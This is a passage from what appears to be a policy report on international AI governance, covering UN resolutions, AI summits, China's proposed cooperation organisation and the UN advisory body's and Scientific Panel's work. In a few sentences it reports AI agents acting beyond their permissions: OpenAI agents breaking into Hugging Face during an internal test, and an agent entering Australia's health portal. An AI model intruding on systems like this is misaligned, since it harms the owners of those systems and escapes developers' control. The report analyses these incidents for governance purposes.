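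The Assembly resolutions also seem to demand little of the states that supported them, with one possible exception. In the American text, states resolved to stop using AI systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law", a clause GZERO Media quotes. That might have constrained a government that uses AI to watch its citizens, but each state judges its own compliance. China's text asked wealthy countries to help poorer ones catch up, and the United States supported it, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. China's ambassador still used the occasion to criticise American plans to restrict investment in Chinese AI, which Washington's support for the resolution did not oblige it to drop.

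None of the summit statements covers military AI, where states could lose the most by holding back. Separate meetings have addressed it. In The Hague, the United States and China both endorsed a general call for responsible use. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a blueprint that asked for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons. China did not endorse it, but two months later, in Lima, Xi affirmed a narrower principle that covered only the decision itself. In A Coruña in 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a more concrete set of principles, but the United States and China did not.

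In 2024 the Netherlands and South Korea presented a draft resolution on military AI, with more than 60 co-sponsors, to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, the United Nations reported. The draft called for a balanced approach and drew on a planned report of states' views, so it placed fewer demands on governments than the summit blueprint did.

Support for the military texts fell as their wording became more specific, which fits the explanation that states are less willing to sign texts that require more of them. But Trump replaced Biden between the Seoul and A Coruña summits, which may also explain the drop, and his administration has rejected other texts that required very little. The record therefore supports only half of the explanation. The United States and China have never jointly signed a multilateral AI text that required much of them, but they have not always signed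 undemanding ones either. Nobody has yet offered them a text with real limits on development, so these decisions are weak evidence of whether they would accept one in return for something they wanted.

### How safety left the agenda

Ministers in Seoul promised thresholds before the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contains none. It covers access to technology, energy and jobs first, then praises the Bletchley and Seoul summits and notes the voluntary commitments made there. The only specific risk it promises to keep addressing is AI's effect on the reliability of information.

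A year later, the New Delhi Declaration did not contain the words "risk" or "safety". Its short passage on secure and trustworthy AI mentioned a voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks. Companies made two promises of their own at the summit, one of which was to help gather evidence on how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. That evidence could be useful to a labour ministry but would not show whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

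The commitments made at Bletchley and in Seoul were already voluntary, so MeriTalk overstated the change when it interpreted the American signature in New Delhi as a sign of a global shift towards voluntary safety measures. The content of the commitments did change between 2024, when governments volunteered to define severe risks, and 2026, when they volunteered to do other things.

The United States and Britain gave different reasons for refusing to sign the Paris summit statement. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety (Shivaram, 2025, *Vice President Vance lays out AI vision very different from Biden administration's*). He also warned that "excessive regulation" could stifle the industry (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). Britain, which had started the summit series, objected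 that the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance", according to a spokesman quoted by Newsday (2025).

The hosts had their own priorities. The French statement is mostly about narrowing the gap between countries that have AI and countries that lack it. India wanted to focus on economic growth, social inclusion and sustainability, according to The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). That focus is reasonable for a country with hundreds of millions of poor people and few frontier developers. It also made broad agreement easier, since a rival loses little when a third country gets better access to AI. However, the declaration came out a day later than expected, so even this text may have been hard to agree on.

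### The American and allied venues

Two sets of venues have grown up beside the summits, one around the United States and its allies and the other around China.

The G7 consists of the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Italy and Canada, with the European Union taking part. Its main work on frontier AI is the Hiroshima AI Process, under which companies voluntarily report how they manage risks. Officials updated the reporting framework in May 2026, but the leaders' texts at Évian a month later did not mention it, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The leaders instead adopted a declaration on protecting children online, and they discussed supply chains and sharing information about incidents. France, the host, seated the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI with the leaders. G7 members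 can agree on common standards without the consent of China or Russia, but those standards then have little influence on either government.

The network of national AI safety institutes does more technical work. Britain created the first of these government testing bodies after the Bletchley summit, and the United States, Japan and Singapore followed. Ten countries and the European Union agreed to the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), and the United States hosted the network's first meeting in November 2024. The ministers in Seoul expected their institutes to share test data and develop common guidelines, and members have since tested models together. With a common method, other governments are likely to judge AI by tests that British and American specialists helped to design.

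China was not among the network's eleven founding parties, although Beijing has a safety institute. Its absence made it easier for members to share sensitive tests, but the network's results may not convince Chinese officials, who had no part in choosing the method. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which gives it access to the companies whose work would worry China most.

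Since December 2025 the Trump administration has put more effort into Pax Silica, a group that aims to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other materials for AI. By June 2026 the group had 24 signatories, including the European Union, the Netherlands and Germany. Members hope for steady supplies, and the United States gets partners for its technology. But in a closed discussion summarized by Tanner and colleagues, experts raised doubts about what the group can offer without a public plan. Many members also wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models after Washington restricted Anthropic's models.

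### China's initiative and its new organisation

China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. The initiative is a set of principles and has no members or staff. It mainly proposes that countries balance development with safety, keep AI under human control and give developing countries an equal say. China gains when other governments adopt the initiative's language. Li (2024), in *UN Adopts China's Resolution on AI Cooperation*, an article in a Chinese state newspaper, says the UN General Assembly resolution of July 2024 embodies the initiative's core principles. More than 140 countries co-sponsored that resolution.

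In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed creating a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xi promoted the idea that autumn at a summit of Pacific economies, where Trump skipped the leaders' session. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to establish the organization at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, a year after Li's proposal.

According to the chair's statement of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026), WAICO will have its headquarters in Shanghai, be open to all countries and help the Global South develop AI and the capacity to govern it. WAICO had a founding agreement by the end of the conference, but the statement does not show that it had started operating and gives no budget, starting date or duties for members.

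No Western country signed up to WAICO and few African countries took part, although many of the countries it is meant to help are in Africa. Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise called the signing more "optics" than a source of clear commitments. They thought China had done more for other countries by releasing models that anyone can download.

The resolution had 140 co-sponsors, while WAICO has 29 signatories. That gap is perhaps better evidence than anything the two rivals have signed that governments favour commitments that demand little of them. Supporting a resolution takes a diplomat's signature, whereas joining an organisation can mean paying dues and visibly taking China's side. Some governments may just be waiting to see what WAICO does before they join, though.

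The Shanghai conference is both a trade fair and a diplomatic meeting. The presidents or prime ministers of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand attended in 2026, along with Guterres and representatives of more than 100 countries and international organisations. The conference gives Chinese companies a market and lets China present itself as a partner to countries that feel excluded from American technology.

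The conference also kept some of the safety agenda that New Delhi had dropped. The chair's statement calls on leading AI companies to develop frontier models prudently and fit them with guardrails. It also calls for clear limits on what AI agents may decide, ways to trace their behaviour and raise an alarm, and worldwide emergency procedures in case terrorists or criminals misuse AI. These points are close to what American officials were saying that summer. But a chair's statement does not commit the governments attending, and American companies, as the leaders in frontier AI, would have had to change the most.

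China says that none of this competes with the UN, and the same statement supports a central role for the UN and its new AI bodies. Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the Chinese-based World Internet Conference, also recommend a UN-centred system and present WAICO as a contribution to it. They warn that export controls and "technological blockades" leave less room for cooperation. One of the study's two leaders works at Cambridge, but most contributors belong to Chinese institutions, so their agreement with Beijing's position is not surprising. China has good reason to prefer the UN to the G7, since it can count on many more votes in the General Assembly.

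### Acting without the two leaders

Countries outside the rivalry do not have to choose one side. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026, and its president went to Shanghai in July. But belonging to both camps gives a country little control over either. Before the New Delhi summit, many had hoped for "a credible path for middle powers", according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Middle powers are countries with enough wealth or expertise to matter in AI but not enough to lead.

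Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) argues for acting in smaller coalitions. Some would pool computing power, as the European Union plans to do, so that members depend less on American and Chinese systems. Brazil's national plan already supports 100 joint research projects with partners in Latin America and Africa. Other coalitions would agree on rules for a shared problem, such as detecting deepfakes. A company could then show once, rather than in every country, that its product was safe.

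At the UN's Geneva dialogue in July, Costa Rica suggested "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Countries would keep their own laws but use the same terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports. This is mostly technical work, which governments can do without waiting for the United States and China to trust each other. If enough governments adopted the same incident-reporting form, American and Chinese companies might find it easier to use that form everywhere.

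One objection to coalitions without the United States and China is that the danger comes mainly from those two countries. Their companies build almost all frontier AI, so even a perfect agreement among everyone else would not affect most of its development. Chatham House concedes that such coalitions cannot impose binding limits on either country.

Middle powers have some leverage. American companies that want to sell in Europe have to follow the AI Act there. The Netherlands and Taiwan make equipment and chips that neither leading AI power can easily replace. But a government that withheld them to enforce safety rules would risk retaliation from a much stronger state, and Taiwan depends on American protection.

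Rules for selling AI also come too late to prevent some dangers. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal test, so a law that applied only once the model went on sale in Europe would not have stopped them. To prevent similar cases, somebody would have to supervise development itself, and in the United States only American authorities can compel a company to accept that.

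Other governments can still prepare for AI incidents that reach them. After an AI agent entered its health portal, Australia could have described the intrusion to other countries so that they could check their own systems. A shared reporting format would speed up such warnings and would not require agreement from Washington or Beijing. Finding out why the agent did it would be harder, because the records of its training and instructions belong to OpenAI.

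## What the UN High-level Advisory Body was asked to do and what it proposed

Governments outside the US-China rivalry have looked to the UN partly because it includes them as well as both rivals. But the first serious plan for an international body of AI experts came from two G7 members.

### Two earlier attempts

President Emmanuel Macron of France proposed an international panel on AI in March 2018, according to United Nations University's *Why We Need an Intergovernmental Panel for Artificial Intelligence*. His model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in which scientists assess climate research for governments. That June, in the Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he and the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, called for a "study group" that could become a global point of reference on AI research.

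By December 2018, France and Canada were calling their proposed body the International Panel on AI. Under the mandate published by the Canadian prime minister's office, the panel would write reports at its members' request and set up working groups on subjects such as privacy and the future of work. It could guide government policy but not make rules. France planned to launch it at the G7 summit in Biarritz in August 2019, according to Global Government Forum's *French and Canadians to launch global panel on ethical AI*.

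The United States refused to take part. *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* (Simonite, 2020, WIRED) reported that the White House called the body unnecessary bureaucracy that could slow AI development by being too cautious. The Trump administration also thought the plan focused too much on regulation and too little on research, according to Fox News' *US technology chief warns China twisting AI to target critics*.

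In May 2020, after a year of negotiation, the United States joined what had become the Global Partnership on AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, said his team had worked hard to make clear that the partnership "would not be a standard-setting or policy-making body", according to LatestLY's *US Joins G7 Artificial Intelligence Group to Counter China*. The original panel's mandate had included neither role. American diplomats objected to the Scientific Panel on similar grounds in 2026.

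Kratsios also said the United States joined to promote shared democratic principles as a counter to China's use of technology against civil liberties, according to Inquirer's *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China*. The founders were 14 countries and the European Union, without China or Russia, and they wanted to "bridge the gap between theory and practice on AI policy", according to Science|Business' *Global artificial intelligence research council launches*. The original plan had not promised China a seat either, but a panel set up to assess the science could have admitted China later more easily than a group the United States joined to counter it.

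In 2018 UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened a panel on digital cooperation, chaired by the philanthropist Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, a founder of the Chinese company Alibaba. He asked it how governments, companies and others could work together on digital technology in general, so AI was only a small part of its June 2019 report. The panel recommended that people should be able to explain AI systems' decisions and be held accountable for them, and that machines should never make life-and-death decisions. It also proposed three ways to govern digital technology globally, none of them specific to AI.

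Guterres followed this up in 2020 with a plan that included an expert body on AI. According to the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), he did not convene it until October 2023, almost a year after the release of ChatGPT made the subject urgent for governments.

### The mandate and the members

Guterres asked the High-level Advisory Body for two reports. The first, due by the end of 2023, was to set out options for governing AI internationally. The second, due by the end of August 2024, could give detailed recommendations on the "functions, form, and timelines" of a new international agency. Under its terms of reference, the body also had to avoid duplicating other forums and respect "national, regional, and industry prerogatives". These restrictions made it harder for the members to propose a powerful agency.

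Guterres chose the members from government nominees and people who had answered a public call. The United Nations counts more than 2,000 nominations, while the Advisory Body's slides give more than 1,800 nominees from 128 countries, possibly because some people were nominated more than once. He picked 39 people from 33 countries, including his technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill. Table 8 lists the members from the three rival powers and from technology companies, with their nationalities and jobs as given in the United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023).

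Table 8. Members from the rival powers and technology companies, October 2023

| Group | Members |
|---|---|
| Listed under the United States | Ian Bremmer (Eurasia Group), Vilas Dhar (Patrick J. McGovern Foundation), Alondra Nelson (Institute for Advanced Study) |
| Listed under China | Zeng Yi (Chinese Academy of Sciences), Zhang Linghan (China University of Political Science and Law) |
| Listed under Russia | Anna Abramova (MGIMO University) |
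| Technology companies | James Manyika (Google), Natasha Crampton (Microsoft), Mira Murati (OpenAI), Nazneen Rajani (Hugging Face), Hiroaki Kitano (Sony) |

The members' nationalities understate the American presence on the body. Manyika, Crampton, Murati and Rajani all worked for American companies, but the UN listed them under Zimbabwe, New Zealand, Albania and India. No member worked for a Chinese company. Spain, Germany, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had serving officials on the body, but the US government did not.

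All members served in a personal capacity. Their final report gives what they called a "majority consensus", which did not require anyone to endorse every point. The presence of Chinese and Russian academics on the body therefore does not show that Beijing or Moscow agreed with the report.

The members had a year to do their work. They published an interim report within two months, then held 18 expert sessions on particular subjects, with more than 500 participants, and received more than 250 written submissions before writing the final report. Gill's office visited China and Silicon Valley in April 2024. It also surveyed 348 experts from 68 countries, including 72 Americans and 14 Chinese, about the risks of AI. The office chose whom to invite from its own contacts and the members', so the results reflect the views of people already close to the process.

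### The gaps it found

The Advisory Body concluded that there were plenty of documents about AI but that most countries had no part in them. It examined seven non-UN international initiatives: the AI principles of the OECD (a group of mostly wealthy countries) and the G20, the drafting of a Council of Europe treaty, and statements by the Global Partnership on AI, the G7, and the Bletchley and Seoul summits.

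The G7 countries had joined all of them, and 118 countries had joined none. Another 21 had joined only one, so 139 of the UN's 193 members, or 72%, had joined at most one. Those 118 countries included 48 of Africa's 54 but none from the UN's group of Western European and similar states.

The choice of initiatives partly explains these figures. Only seven countries could have signed the G7's statement, and the Advisory Body left out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the two General Assembly resolutions of 2024, in which almost every country had a say. The figures are good evidence that small groups of wealthy countries had written many of the early texts. They are less useful for judging safety, because most of the 118 countries do not build frontier AI. For safety, it matters more that China had joined only two of the initiatives counted, the G20 principles and the Bletchley Declaration.

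The Advisory Body also found poor coordination. It listed 27 UN-related instruments that might apply to AI, on subjects such as trade and human rights, and 23 of these were binding. It also listed 29 UN documents specifically about AI, none of them binding. Different agencies had written these instruments and documents without a common plan. Finally, it found that governments lacked ways to turn promises into results. Many countries had neither the money nor the computers to use AI well, and none of the world's 100 most powerful computing clusters was in a developing country.

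### The seven recommendations

The best-known proposal was for an independent scientific panel. AI companies know far more about their systems than governments do, and officials find it hard to tell real progress from hype. The Advisory Body wanted 30 to 50 unpaid experts to publish a yearly report on AI's abilities and risks, quarterly digests on how AI could help with development, and extra reports when a new danger appeared. It did not expect them to do their own research. It suggested appointing the panel's members much as Guterres had appointed the Advisory Body. Governments instead gave the General Assembly the final decision, which allowed the United States to force a vote on the names.

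Governments would discuss the panel's findings at a policy dialogue, held twice a year alongside existing UN meetings. The dialogue was meant to help the many countries that other forums left out, and to make national rules easier to combine. States could also voluntarily report AI incidents that had stretched or overwhelmed their own agencies. Australia could have used it to describe the agent that entered its health portal. Governments agreed to the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, but did not mention incidents when they did so.

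The Advisory Body proposed a standards exchange to address confusion among technical bodies. The main international organisations had 3 AI standards between them in 2018 and 117 by the middle of 2024, yet they had no agreed definitions of terms such as "safety" or "fairness". Two countries that mean different things by "safe" cannot easily compare their test results. The exchange would keep a register of definitions and standards, compare them and identify what was missing, but would not write any itself.

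Two proposals were meant to help poorer countries use AI. A network of training centres, with at least one or two in each region, would share teachers, data and computing time. A global fund would help pay for this. The Advisory Body estimated that $350 million to $1 billion a year was needed, including donated computing and expertise. That was less than 1% of private investment in AI in 2023. Raising this could still be difficult. The UN's existing Joint SDG Fund, which supports development projects, had received only $83,155 from the private sector in more than six years.

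The Advisory Body added a global data framework to its proposals after readers of its interim report complained that it contained too little about how companies obtain and use training data. Under the framework, governments would agree on common definitions and standards for recording where training data came from. They could also write template contracts for sharing it. One option was a data trust, in which people let trustees decide who may use their data and for what purpose. For example, a group of hospitals could use a trust to let researchers train a diagnostic model on patients' records while the hospitals kept their legal rights over those records.

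Finally, the Advisory Body proposed a small AI office within the UN's own staff, reporting to the Secretary-General, to support the other bodies and coordinate the agencies. It would focus on civilian uses of AI.

### What governments accepted

UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024, within days of the advisory body's final report. Table 9 shows what they did with each recommendation, at the time and afterwards.

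Table 9. What happened to the seven recommendations

| Recommendation | What governments and UN bodies did |
|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Agreed to it in the Compact, created it in August 2025 and appointed 40 members in February 2026 |
| Twice-yearly policy dialogue | Agreed to a dialogue in the Compact, and first met in July 2026 |
| Standards exchange | Called on standards organisations to work together, and three of them later built a shared database |
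| Network of training centres | Promised to support partnerships on training and access to computing, without creating the network |
| Global fund | Asked Guterres for voluntary financing options, which he set out in 2025 |
| Data framework | Asked a UN commission to form a working group on data governance in general |
| AI office | Agreed to an office for all digital technologies, which opened in January 2025 |

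The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set up the panel and dialogue promised in the Compact. That took 11 months, including several months of negotiation in New York, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. Governments formally launched the dialogue in September 2025, according to IISD's *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance*.

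Governments went furthest with the two proposals that mainly required them to receive reports and attend meetings, though they changed both. They were more cautious about proposals involving money, computers or data. In the summit texts, too, commitments that demanded little won support most easily.

It is less clear how much the Advisory Body influenced them. IISD, a Canadian research organisation, traces the Scientific Panel to the Advisory Body's recommendation. But Macron had proposed something similar in 2018, and negotiators had included a panel and a dialogue in drafts of the Compact since the spring of 2024. They could not have got the idea from the final report, which was published in September, though they may have taken it from the interim report or from talking to the members. There is better evidence of influence on the global fund, because governments referred in the Compact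 to the Advisory Body's recommendation on it and asked for more advice.

### Why it did not propose an agency

The Advisory Body did not recommend an international AI agency. It said its consultations had convinced it that nobody had yet made the case for one with powers to monitor and enforce, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. Some people who commented on the interim report also pointed out that an agency could not enforce treaty obligations until states had accepted them, while others wanted a new body with "muscle and teeth".

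The usual model for such a body is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Its members get help with peaceful uses of nuclear technology, such as power and medicine. In return, most promise not to build nuclear weapons and let inspectors check their materials. The IAEA has full inspection agreements with 182 states and can report violations to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions.

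An AI agency built this way could set safety standards, investigate incidents and verify that states were keeping their agreements. It could offer computing power or access to models in exchange for inspections. The best argument for starting early is that AI moves quickly, and the Advisory Body warned that if governments wait for a threat to emerge, they may respond too late. It noted that limits on chemical weapons began with the Hague Conventions of 1899 and led to a full convention 94 years later, in 1993. That history is an encouraging sign that weak rules can grow stronger, but it also shows that the process can take decades.

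The Advisory Body argued that AI is much harder to inspect than nuclear energy. Nuclear weapons are expensive to build, difficult to hide, and require particular materials that states mostly control. AI is a loose term for many technologies, private companies own the most powerful systems, and turning AI into a weapon may be inexpensive and easy to hide.

This argument is more convincing for the use of AI than for its development. A criminal can run a stolen model on a modest number of computers, but training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips. Belfield's figures suggest these chips could be easier to track than many nuclear goods. An agency could therefore begin by checking only the largest training projects, although more efficient training methods would make that less useful over time.

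Rivalry is a bigger problem for the nuclear model. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France may keep nuclear weapons, and they decide which of their civilian sites to offer for inspection. The IAEA's strictest checks apply to countries that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. With AI, the countries that most need inspecting would be the United States and China, the two best able to refuse. They also have less need for the technical help that persuades other countries to accept inspectors.

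The Advisory Body considered some less demanding models:

- In civil aviation, governments and industry agree on safety standards through a UN agency. Countries can keep out aircraft that do not meet them.
- The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, has no treaty. Its members review each other, and a country that ignores its recommendations damages its own reputation.
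- CERN, the European physics laboratory, pools money, equipment and researchers. An AI version could give more countries access to advanced research.

An AI agent can cause harm abroad while its developer is still testing it, so countries cannot rely on stopping it at the border as they can an unsafe aircraft. This weakens the comparison with aviation, which is otherwise the most appealing because companies want access to large markets. Peer review would be easier to start because it needs no treaty, but a government that thinks it is in a race may care more about its lead than its reputation.

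The Advisory Body did suggest when governments should reconsider. The triggers it named were AI systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state; signs of superintelligence; and the prospect of AI that people could not control or contain. It suggested asking the scientific panel to commission research on the question, but left any decision to governments.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how hard these triggers would be to apply. It looked like a loss of control, yet investigators could trace the agents to OpenAI. The Advisory Body had not said how much control people must lose before governments should act, or who should decide whether they had lost it. A government that opposed an agency could accept the triggers and still deny that an incident had met them.

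### Objections and replies

The Advisory Body's proposals addressed concerns about dangerous models alongside farming data and fellowships for students. Its members admitted that they had hesitated between what was feasible and what was ambitious, and had decided to attempt both. There is also a political case for breadth, because most UN members are more likely to need affordable computers than protection from a model they trained themselves, and their votes decide what the General Assembly creates. But breadth leaves experts and officials less time for the most severe risks.

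Those risks had a modest place in the Advisory Body's work from the beginning. When Guterres launched it, he spoke of AI's potential for good and the harm from malicious use "without entering into a host of doomsday scenarios", according to the United Nations' *UN Secretary-General launches AI Advisory Body on risks, opportunities, and international governance* (2023). Three of the Body's expert sessions dealt with peace and security, but none had loss of control as its stated subject. The members said they did not know whether a utopian or a dystopian future was more likely, so they concentrated on near-term risks and opportunities.

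The advisory body did consider the worst cases. One member, Jaan Tallinn, had co-founded a research centre on existential risk at Cambridge. The final report raises the possibility of banning AI that nobody could contain, and proposes that the new office start its work on the dialogue by addressing thresholds for dangerous AI. But it has no plan for how discussing thresholds would lead a government to enforce one.

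Company members have a conflict of interest. *International AI ethics panel must be independent* (2019), an article in *Nature*, argued that the Canadian and French panel would need protection from undue influence. In 2023, a senior vice-president of Google became co-chair of the UN advisory body, which was considering whether the world needed an agency to oversee companies like Google. The body decided against one for the time being. The UN answered that members served as individuals and that companies had expertise it needed.

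It is hard to tell whether the five company members, out of 39, affected the result, since governments' reluctance to pay for an agency explains the decision just as well. The members also criticised the industry, writing that companies often cite "safety" to keep details of their systems secret, and that a few firms should not make decisions that affect everyone. When the final report came out, Guterres likewise said there had been serious concerns about AI's power lying with a few countries and companies, according to the United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board's Report 'a Crucial Milestone'*.

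The recommendations' most important weakness is that they do little about rivalry between the leading powers. The Advisory Body mentioned arms races and international suspicion, and hoped that countries would form habits of cooperation by working together on training and research. It also thought regular meetings could help states that distrust each other communicate in a crisis. These hopes are reasonable, but the proposals give neither the United States nor China a way to check whether the other is neglecting safety. When the two governments finally agreed on a communication line for AI emergencies in September 2026, they negotiated it between themselves.

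## How the UN Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue work

The two UN bodies that governments did create, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, could not have negotiated that line for them. Both work under resolution 79/325, which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The four-page resolution determines who can sit on the Panel, what they may write about and how the UN can pay for their work.

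### Choosing 40 experts

The Secretary-General first publishes his criteria and invites people to apply. Governments can nominate candidates, and he must give their nominations "due consideration" but does not have to accept them. He then recommends 40 people to the UN General Assembly, which makes the appointments. Because he chooses whom to recommend, governments cannot simply fill the Panel with their own officials.

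No more than two members of the Panel may share a nationality. The United States, China and Germany have two each, and 34 other countries have one each. Americans and Chinese hold 10% of the seats, although their countries have 90% of the known computing power. Without the limit, a Secretary-General looking only for technical expertise might have chosen many more Americans and Chinese, and other governments would have had less reason to trust the Panel.

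The same limit applies to affiliation, so that one company or university cannot dominate. It does not cover the country where members work, so a dozen members of different nationalities could all teach at American universities.

The Assembly also asked for regional and gender balance. Eight members come from African countries, most of which had no part in the early international texts on AI. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They chose Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

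Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. The resolution gives governments no way to recall them. This protects the two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, who sit on a panel that their government opposed.

Candidates have to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their judgement, and members have to keep doing so. A member who assesses the safety of a model should not be able to hide shares in the company that built it. But the Assembly barred only UN employees outright. It did not specify who decides whether an interest is serious enough to exclude anyone else, and it did not require anyone to publish the disclosures.

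Ukraine ran into the limits of this rule when the Assembly voted on the members in February 2026. Its representative said that the expert nominated by Russia had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. Ukraine abstained because the Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so it could not reject just one. Separate votes would have let the Assembly consider Ukraine's objection fairly, but would also have let rival states reject each other's experts.

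### What the Panel may write about

The Panel must produce one summary report a year and can add shorter briefs on particular subjects. It assesses existing research and does not run experiments, so it is cheap and quick but depends on what others choose to publish. Because its members must not prescribe policy, a government can support the Panel without committing to the policies its members prefer.

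Negotiators tightened the exclusion of military AI over successive drafts. An early UN General Assembly draft mentioned the non-military domain only in describing the Global Digital Compact. A later draft, in June 2025, described the resolution itself as focusing on non-military AI. By 17 July the text confined "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue" to the non-military domain, and the final version kept this wording.

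Excluding military uses from the remit of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI keeps its experts away from military secrets and avoids a second forum alongside the UN talks on autonomous weapons. It probably also made military powers more willing to let the resolution pass. But the Panel can discuss a criminal who uses a model to attack a power grid, and not an army that uses the same model to do so. The Panel also decided that it could not cover military aspects of chemical and biological misuse.

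### Money and staff

The Assembly gave the Panel no budget of its own. It asked the Secretary-General to support the Panel and the Dialogue "within existing resources" and invited governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions. These contributions must be public, so readers can check whether an AI company is paying for an assessment of its own products.

The first donors were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropic organisation. Neither the American nor the Chinese government was among them. Donors can stop paying if they dislike a report. Money from the UN's regular budget would be steadier, but the United States pays the largest share of that budget and would have had another reason to object.

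Three people from the United Nations University helped with drafting. They answered to the Panel for the content and wording, to keep officials from steering the conclusions. But the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the Panel's staff and helped review the candidates for the Panel. The rules therefore protect the Panel better against governments than against the UN itself.

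### The vote and the American objection

The United States let the resolution pass in August 2025, although it was willing to vote alone. At the same meeting, it cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, according to UN Press' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. It objected to the Panel six months later, when Guterres proposed its members.

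The United States lost the vote on 12 February 2026 by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining it. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the remaining 72 UN members did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to The Republic.

The United Nations reported that the American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to regulate technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition in this century. Inquirer quotes a blunter statement, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies". She feared that authoritarian governments could influence such bodies and use them to promote surveillance.

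It is reasonable to worry about authoritarian influence in any UN body. Two Chinese members and one Russian among the Panel's 40 cannot get a finding adopted on their own, though they could find allies. The first report shows little sign that they did. It cites a 37-country study that found language models rate countries with tighter media control more favourably, and it warns that AI lets governments monitor whole populations. A Panel under Beijing's influence would probably have left out both passages.

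The American complaint about how Guterres chose the members has more merit. The Assembly required him to publish criteria but not to explain why he preferred one candidate to another. Thousands of unsuccessful candidates, and the governments that nominated some of them, could not check his reasoning.

The United States took the same position in the Security Council in September 2026. It has a veto there, so fear of being outvoted cannot be its only reason for objecting. Yet that same month Trump agreed with Xi to set up a dialogue and an incident channel. His administration seems willing to discuss AI risks with a rival as long as no international body gains authority over American companies.

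Supporters of the Panel wanted different things from it. Uruguay spoke in February for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, and asked for a fair part in shaping the rules. China wanted the Panel to treat help for countries with less capacity as a "core issue". Cyprus, speaking for the European Union and 15 other countries, stressed scientific independence. Britain asked the Panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

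### Three months to write a report

The Panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. Its members met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The report covers seven domains, including farming, child safety and cyberattacks, and cites 386 sources.

The Panel's members used a rule of "broad consensus", under which nobody had to endorse every point. No single member could block a finding, so a government could not block one through a single sympathetic member. But readers cannot tell whether 39 members supported a sentence or only 25. Britain had asked the members to make public how they settled disputes, among other things, but their short account of how they worked did not cover this.

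The haste caused at least one slip. In the summary, the members write that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, without naming a country. In the chapter on the economy, they put the figure at roughly 60% compared with 1940, for the United States. The slip doesn't affect AI safety, but a labour minister elsewhere who read only the summary could mistake an American figure for a global one.

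The Panel's report summarised other people's research, and some of its evidence on dangerous models came from the companies that built them. Its account of what Anthropic's Mythos could do, for instance, draws partly on Anthropic's own publications. Members who are independent of governments and companies still have to work with what companies disclose. Amandeep Singh Gill, whose office coordinates the Panel's staff, therefore claimed too much when he said, according to the United Nations, that the realities the report described were now "independently verified, and impossible to set aside". The Panel called the report preliminary and planned to consult outside experts more widely afterwards.

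### The evidence dilemma and other findings

The central warning of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is that policymakers need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but "by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late to make them". The Panel calls this the evidence dilemma and gives several reasons why evidence arrives late.

Developers know much more about their models than governments do. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. The Panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which outsiders assess to a common standard. Without something similar for AI, it writes, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

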